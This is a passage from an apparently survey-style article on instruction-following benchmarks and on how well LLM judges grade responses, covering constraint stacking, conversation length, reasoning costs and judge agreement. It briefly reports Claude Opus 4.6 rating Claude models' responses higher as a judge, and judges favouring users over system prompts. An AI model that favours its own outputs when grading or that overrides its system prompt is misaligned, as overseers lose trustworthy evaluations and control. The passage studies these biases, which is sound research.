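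Vasileva also found that failures within a response were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067, where 0 means no connection. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. But in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), about 12% of compatible instruction pairs failed far more often than their separate rates predicted, although the stated confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, suggests a somewhat lower share. In one response, GPT-5 mini broke four instructions by obeying another to output JSON.

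ComplexIF's filter probably removes many such conflicts, because it keeps a task only if a strong model can satisfy all its constraints. The remaining tasks with two or three constraints would then have easier or more compatible constraints, which could explain why models met individual constraints more often in them. On unfiltered requests, the pass rate might fall more steeply as constraints are added.

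### No decline between four and ten turns

Xu and colleagues tested whether the share of models that solve a task depends on the length of the conversation. The share rose by 0.53 percentage points with each extra turn (standard error 0.46). The 95% confidence interval is about −0.4 to +1.4 points per turn, which allows a fall of at most about 2 points between four turns and ten. By comparison, going from one constraint to two lowers the share by 13 points.

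Models also met constraints from the first message about as often as constraints given just before the final reply. These two results are not fully independent, because the first constraint in a ten-turn conversation is always ten turns old. But the rate at which models met the later constraints did not consistently decline either.

Two other benchmarks support the view that multiple turns alone do little harm. In *SWE-IF*, models followed coding instructions better when given them over several turns than all at once, perhaps because they could fix one thing at a time. In *TurnFlow*, nine models passed 87% to 96% of scenarios that required them to track changing details despite distractions, but averaged only about 25% on scenarios where they needed to question a plan that had become unrealistic or no longer made sense.

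However, ComplexIF's verifiable split has no conversations shorter than four turns, so it can't show whether performance drops between one turn and four. Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on both ComplexIF and the original, single-turn IFBench. The models passed 28% to 51% of IFBench's prompts, some of which have two constraints, but each scored 4.5 to 13.8 points lower on ComplexIF tasks with only one constraint. The conversation may explain the drop, but the two tests also differ in their topics and their mix of constraints. Giving models the same ComplexIF constraints in a single message would show whether the conversation is responsible.

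### Why accuracy can still fall over 50 turns

Canaverde and colleagues found that accuracy with a single constraint fell by 26 points over SEQUOR's 50 turns. If the decline were steady, accuracy would fall by only about 3 points between turns 4 and 10, barely more than ComplexIF's results allow. The different ranges of turns could therefore explain much of the apparent disagreement, but probably not all of it, because models in SEQUOR sometimes lost accuracy much faster after a constraint changed.

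Scoring only the final reply can't explain the difference by itself, since SEQUOR's accuracy at turn 50 is also based on one reply per conversation. The earlier replies matter more. In SEQUOR, the tested model writes them, so its own failures stay in the conversation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their context includes their own earlier ones, although Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not. ComplexIF instead uses fixed histories from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 and keeps only conversations that one of them could still finish correctly.

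TurnFlow tested whether another model's conversation history changes the result, using scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed in their own conversations. When the failing model received the passing model's conversation and wrote only the last reply, 62.5% of its failures became passes. In the reverse swap, 60.4% of passes became failures. No result changed when models reused their own earlier conversations. In Li and colleagues' experiment, replacing a model's replies with "Acknowledged" turned 51% of failures into successes but also 15% of successes into failures. Testing a model on a good history could therefore hide a decline that its own replies would cause.

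The conversations also differ. SEQUOR's user keeps asking new questions, while ComplexIF's user, like Multi-IF's, often asks for revisions to the same piece of work, so the model can copy from an earlier draft.

The type of constraint may matter too. A model can easily reply in Dutch, so if it stops doing so after 30 turns, it has probably forgotten the instruction. Many of ComplexIF's constraints are hard to meet even right after the user states them. When most responses fail anyway, forgetting can't lower the score as much.

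Besides conversation length and the number of constraints, a model may have trouble gathering constraints from different messages. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test with questions about images, up to 20 turns and up to six program-checked constraints. The share of constraints that models followed fell from 81% to 64% during the conversation. Repeating all the constraints at the end raised the share by an average of 22.3 points, so models had been missing some constraints that they could follow. ComplexIF's verifiable split has at most three constraints to find, which may be too few for this problem to appear.

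### Keeping only tasks that a strong model solved

ComplexIF keeps only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 solved, whereas MultiChallenge kept conversations that leading models failed. ComplexIF's filter removes impossible requests, such as a text that must be both all capitals and all lowercase, but the remaining tasks can still be hard. One constraint asks for a story of 26 sentences that start with the letters A to Z in order. At least one of the two models had met this constraint in each of the 31 tasks that include it, but 12 of the 14 tested models failed it in all 369 of their attempts.

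The filter makes the benchmark depend on which model solved the tasks. Almost every tested model scored higher on the 235 verifiable tasks that Opus solved than on the 1,010 that GPT-5.4 solved, by up to 12 points. Opus may also have an advantage on the tasks that the filter kept because Opus had solved them. GPT-5.4 was not among the 14 models tested.

Eight tries also rescue fewer hard tasks than they would if the tries were independent. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent try would solve 94% of tasks in eight. But when Vasileva allowed models five tries, they improved only about two-fifths as much as they would have with independent tries, because they tended to fail the same prompts again. The filter may therefore have discarded many tasks that were possible but didn't suit GPT-5.4 or Opus.

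The filter could even hide an effect of conversation length. If long conversations made constraints harder to meet, more of the long tasks would have failed all eight tries and been removed, and the remaining ones would be unusually easy for their length. Xu and colleagues then evened out the number of tasks at each length. Comparing how many candidate tasks passed the filter at each length would test whether this happened, but they report lengths only for the tasks that passed.

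### Reasoning helps, at a cost

On the verifiable split, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6% and Qwen3.5 9B's from 16.0% to 28.0%. Both gains were larger than the gap of about 7 points between the 27B and 4B models without reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B also scored higher than every proprietary model in the study except Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the main ranking depends heavily on test settings.

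The extra accuracy takes far more computation. The Qwen models' responses grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Qwen3.5 27B used about five times as many tokens for each task passed. GPT-OSS 120B has three selectable levels of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Tasks passed | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.7% | 767 |
| Medium | 16.5% | 1,217 |
| High | 23.1% | 4,088 |

Reasoning can also fail with the wrong sampling settings. When Qwen3.5 9B always chose the most likely next token, it repeated itself until it ran out of space on 73% of tasks. With its developer's recommended settings, this happened on 2%.

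Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check its answer. Vasileva's results make checking look more important. Telling three models to plan first did not increase the number of constraints they could handle, while a second pass to check and correct the answer added one or two at most. But planning on request may not work the same way as reasoning learned in training, so these results don't settle whether planning or checking matters more.

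### Three judges, one set of responses

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B each judged the same responses on the rubric split. Task-level scores differed by 7.1 points on average between the most lenient and the strictest judge, and by up to 8.7. Opus was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. Claude Opus 4.6's own responses scored 82.0% with Opus as judge and 73.3% with GPT-5.5.

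The rankings were nearly identical. The rank correlation between any two judges was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly the same order.

Agreement on individual items looks high at first. Opus and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of the judged items. But about 90% of items pass under any judge, so two judges who handed out passes at random at their usual rates would still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

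$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With chance agreement of about 85%, the kappa for Opus and GPT-5.5 is $(0.945 - 0.85)/(1 - 0.85)$, or about 0.64. The other two pairs have kappas of 0.57 and 0.53, which is only moderate agreement.

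Tasks average about 5.4 judged items each. If disagreements were spread evenly, even the pair of judges that agreed most often would differ on at least one item in about a quarter of tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked whether GPT-OSS 120B favoured its own responses and found no clear sign of it. Their figures allow the same check for Opus. As a judge, Opus scored its own responses 8.3 points higher than the other two judges did on average. The difference was 8.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and between 2.1 and 6.5 for the other 11 models. This fits a mild preference for Claude models, though the difference for Sonnet 4.5 was only 0.1 points above the highest among the other 11.

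Claude Opus 4.6 also ranks first under the other judges, but with GPT-5.5 as judge it leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 1.6 points. Opus also wrote the tasks and the earlier replies, and the benchmark includes only tasks that it could solve. Its first place on the rubric split is therefore much less certain than Gemini's 12-point lead on the verifiable split.

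## IF-RewardBench: how often the grading models are right

To test a judge, researchers collect responses, have people decide which constraints each one meets, and count how often the judge agrees. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and a model answers "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." Human annotators marked the sentence count and grammar as correct and the ban on "e" as broken. A judge that passes all three criteria gets two of the three verdicts right.

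As in ComplexIF, simple agreement can overstate how accurate a judge is when most constraints are met. A judge that always answered "yes" would match 85.0% of MCJudgeBench's 653 labels, while Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85.8% and GPT-5.2, with reasoning, matched 80.9%. But both models were much better than that judge at spotting constraints that a response had broken or only partly met. On macro-F1, which weights the labels "yes", "partial" and "no" equally, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.60 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.62, while always answering "yes" would score about 0.31.

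### Ranking several responses to one instruction

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges on 842 instructions: 393 single-turn, 202 multi-turn and 247 with a system prompt. Many of the instructions come from other benchmarks, including IFBench, Multi-IF, MultiChallenge, SysBench and IHEval. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote all eight responses, so they are similar in style and differ mainly in which constraints they meet.

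Programs labelled the constraints that came with a checking script. For the rest, two people judged each response separately, and a third resolved their disagreements. The researchers then used the labels to build a preference graph, which records which responses are better than others. One response is better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. Four packing lists show how this works.

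| Packing list | Under 120 words | No commas | Friendly | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | B, C and D |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | D |
| C | No | No | Yes | None |
| D | Yes | No | No | None |

B meets more constraints than C, but the graph doesn't rank them, because a user might care more about tone than about length and commas. People also checked every pair and removed the ambiguous ones, which left about 11 pairs per instruction.

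The judge's score is a Kendall correlation. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{N_{\text{right}} - N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{right}} + N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $N_{\text{right}}$ and $N_{\text{wrong}}$ are the numbers of pairs that the judge puts in the right and wrong order. A judge that gets everything right except for placing D above B has three pairs right and one wrong, so it scores 0.5. Guessing scores about 0, and a judge that reverses every pair scores −1. The version in the paper, $\tau_b$, also adjusts for ties.

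Earlier tests of judges mostly asked them to choose between two responses or to pick the best of several. A judge can pick the best packing list just by recognising that A has no faults, but to rank all four it must also recognise that B is better than D, although both have faults. Training depends on ranking flawed responses correctly, because algorithms such as GRPO compare all the responses in a group, and sometimes none is perfect.

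### With and without a checklist

The judges work in two modes. In constraint assessment, the judge receives a checklist of the constraints and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each. The response's score is the share of "yes" verdicts. In overall assessment, the judge compares responses two at a time without a checklist and decides which follows the instructions better. The researchers then turn the results into a ranking with Elo ratings, as in chess.

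| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist | Without: single-turn | Without: multi-turn | Without: system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | Not tested | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | Not tested | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 |
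| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.054 | 0.098 | 0.127 | −0.062 |

Ignoring ties, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.609 means it ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, compared with about 88% for people who had not helped to write the labels. Reward models, which developers train specifically to score responses, did worst. The best of them scored 0.133 without a checklist.

The checklist made little difference on single-turn items, where Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher without it (0.589) than with it (0.561). On multi-turn and system-prompt items, a judge without a checklist first has to work out which earlier instructions still apply. With the checklist, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.599 on multi-turn items and 0.555 on system-prompt items, well above its scores without one.

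The judges' main weakness was that they missed violations. On constraints that responses had met, Gemini 3 Pro's F1 score was 0.909, close to the 0.923 for people. On broken constraints, it scored 0.681, while people scored 0.744 and Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.251. Missed violations raise every model's benchmark score, and raise weak models' scores most. Suppose one model meets 90% of constraints and another meets 70%, and the judge misses 40% of violations but makes no other mistakes. The judge would score the models at 94% and 82%, shrinking the gap between them from 20 points to 12.

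Judges were better at checking numbers and formats than at checking style or role-play situations, where they also lagged furthest behind people. They had more difficulty with conditional instructions and chains of tasks than with constraints that apply all at once. They were also less accurate on responses from stronger models, so a judge that was accurate enough for models from 2024 may be less accurate on newer ones.

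A judge's weakness matters less when it only has to pick one good response. On 300 new requests, Gemini 3 Flash used checklists to choose the best of eight responses, and its choices met 85.1% of constraints. Qwen2.5 7B, whose ranking score with a checklist was 0.094, chose responses that met 80.7%.

### Judges that side with the user

In one IF-RewardBench example, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is a good place for a holiday and requests at least two sentences in single quotation marks. One response follows the system prompt and the other follows the user. Gemini 3 Flash correctly chose the first, but GPT-5 mini and GLM-4.6 chose the second. GLM-4.6 identified the conflict but gave priority to the user's request on the grounds that it was newer and more specific.

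About a fifth of the system-prompt instructions come from IHEval, and they often contain such conflicts. The table gives the judges' scores on these items without a checklist.

| Judge | Score on IHEval items |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.211 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.397 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.474 |
| GLM-4.6 | −0.568 |

A negative score means the judge did worse than guessing. GLM-4.6 ordered only about 22% of pairs as the instruction hierarchy requires, which suggests that it consistently favored the user's instruction rather than making random mistakes.

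This bias does the most harm on system-prompt items that contain a conflict. Wen and colleagues found system prompts much harder to judge than single-turn requests, but the conflicts seem to explain most of the difference. If each setting's score is a plain average over its instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 both score about 0.38 on system-prompt items without conflicts, which is close to DeepSeek-V3.2's single-turn score of 0.397 and slightly above GLM-4.6's. Without the conflicts, multi-turn conversations would be the hardest setting for both judges.

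Published system-prompt scores are less exposed to this bias than these results might suggest, because IHEval grades responses with programs, and SysBench and AdvancedIF give the judge criteria that already specify what a good response must do. The risk is greater when a judge chooses the better of two whole responses. Training a model on such choices could teach it to ignore its system prompt whenever a user objects.

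### CompliBench: finding the broken rule in a service conversation

SysBench gives its judge a short list of the constraints for each turn. Checking a company's own customer-service agent is harder, because the judge must work out which rule in a long document applies at each point. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 318 simulated conversations with airline, healthcare and insurance agents, averaging 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations per conversation.

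The researchers planted the violations, so they didn't need people to find them. They had a language model rewrite real companies' guidelines, such as transferring customers immediately when they ask for a human, to conflict with the originals. An agent then followed a document in which altered versions replaced 30% of the workflow steps, and sometimes another rule too. Whenever the agent acted on an altered rule, the pipeline recorded a violation at that turn.

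The judge sees the conversation and the original guidelines. For each of the agent's turns, it must name the guideline that applies and decide whether the agent broke it. There are three scores:

- The first covers turns without a violation. The judge must name the right guideline and find no violation.
- The second covers turns with a violation. The judge only has to flag the violation, even if it names the wrong guideline.
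- The third is the share of conversations in which the judge gets both the guideline and the verdict right at every turn.

The next table averages the results over the three industries.

| Judge | Compliant turns | Violations caught | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.6% | 93.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 88.3% | 87.9% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 87.3% | 84.5% | 38.6% |
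| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 80.9% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.7% | 87.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.5% | 28.7% | 1.6% |

GPT-4o, which grades SysBench and RealGuardrails, missed nearly half of the violations. Many of the errors behind the low whole-conversation scores consisted only of naming the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57% of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns and 70% of its missed violations.

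In its other errors, GPT-5 was often too strict on compliant turns, for example insisting on exact wording when the guideline allowed a paraphrase. It was also too lenient on turns with violations, and accepted an agent that kept talking to a customer instead of transferring the call.

After Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,400 airline examples from the same pipeline, with reasoning written by GPT-5, it beat GPT-5 in all three industries at catching violations and judging whole conversations. Qwen3-8B may have learned what this pipeline's violations look like as well as how to apply guidelines, so its lead might not carry over to mistakes that agents make on their own.

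The pipeline also kept an altered rule only if one LLM judge missed the violation and another confirmed that the agent's behaviour had changed. This makes the test hard, but it may also have let in some changes that broke no rule, in which case a judge would lose points for correctly passing the turn.

### What makes a judge more accurate

Judges can be considerably more accurate when asked about one criterion at a time. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking about the whole rubric at once, using items from benchmarks such as SysBench and AdvancedIF. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% with the whole rubric. Both scores include a gain of about 7 points from having the model explain its reasoning before each verdict.

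Asking about each criterion separately costs more, since a response with ten criteria needs ten calls. It's also unclear how much strong reasoning models gain from separate questions. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods only on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B. Wen and colleagues put the whole checklist in one call and say large reasoning models do better that way.

Programs can replace grading models for criteria that have an exact answer, as they do in Xu and colleagues' ComplexIF. GPT-4o judged only 61% of RubricEval's criteria about order correctly. Some countable constraints still need a model, because a program can count the words in a title but may not be able to tell which lines are titles. ComplexBench uses a sensible compromise, in which a model picks out the passage and a program checks it.

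Using several judges is most useful for finding the verdicts that a person should check. When four judges all agreed in RubricEval, they matched human annotators 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, worse than the best single judge, OpenAI's o3, at 79.9%. Taking the majority of five verdicts from a single judge, GLM-4.6, raised its score on IF-RewardBench from 0.422 to 0.484, but more votes brought no further gain.

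Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a test of five judges from October, found that clearer rubrics made the judges agree more with one another but not with people. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 81.5% of 454 criteria for health advice, but they could share the same mistakes.

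Results also depend on what the judge is shown. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (October 2026) reported that this mattered more than the choice among three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. When a judge saw a user's request but not the constraints, a model that revised its answers on the judge's advice followed instructions less well than before, and it got worse with each round.

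A written grading procedure can also help. In *Skill-RM* (2026), such a procedure raised Qwen3.5-27B's no-checklist score on IF-RewardBench from 0.411 to 0.524, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash. The model still scored lowest on system prompts, at 0.413.

Finally, benchmark makers should name the judge and keep it fixed. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B. When the judges graded the whole rubric in one call without explanation, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the criteria as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. When they graded one criterion per call, with reasoning, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. That 12-point gap is still larger than the shifts of about 7 points in ComplexIF.

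The judge's prompt and settings need to stay fixed as well. In MCJudgeBench, changing the prompt's layout or order altered 3% to 9% of the commercial judges' verdicts, even though the task was the same. Across five runs of an identical prompt, with some randomness, the verdict varied on 14.7% of constraints for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A stable judge isn't necessarily accurate, since it can make the same mistake every time, and eventually a better judge will be worth adopting. IF-RewardBench, CompliBench, RubricEval and MCJudgeBench all predate the models released in the second half of 2026, which may well be better judges. A benchmark that saves every model's responses can switch to a newer judge and keep its scores comparable by having that judge regrade all of them.
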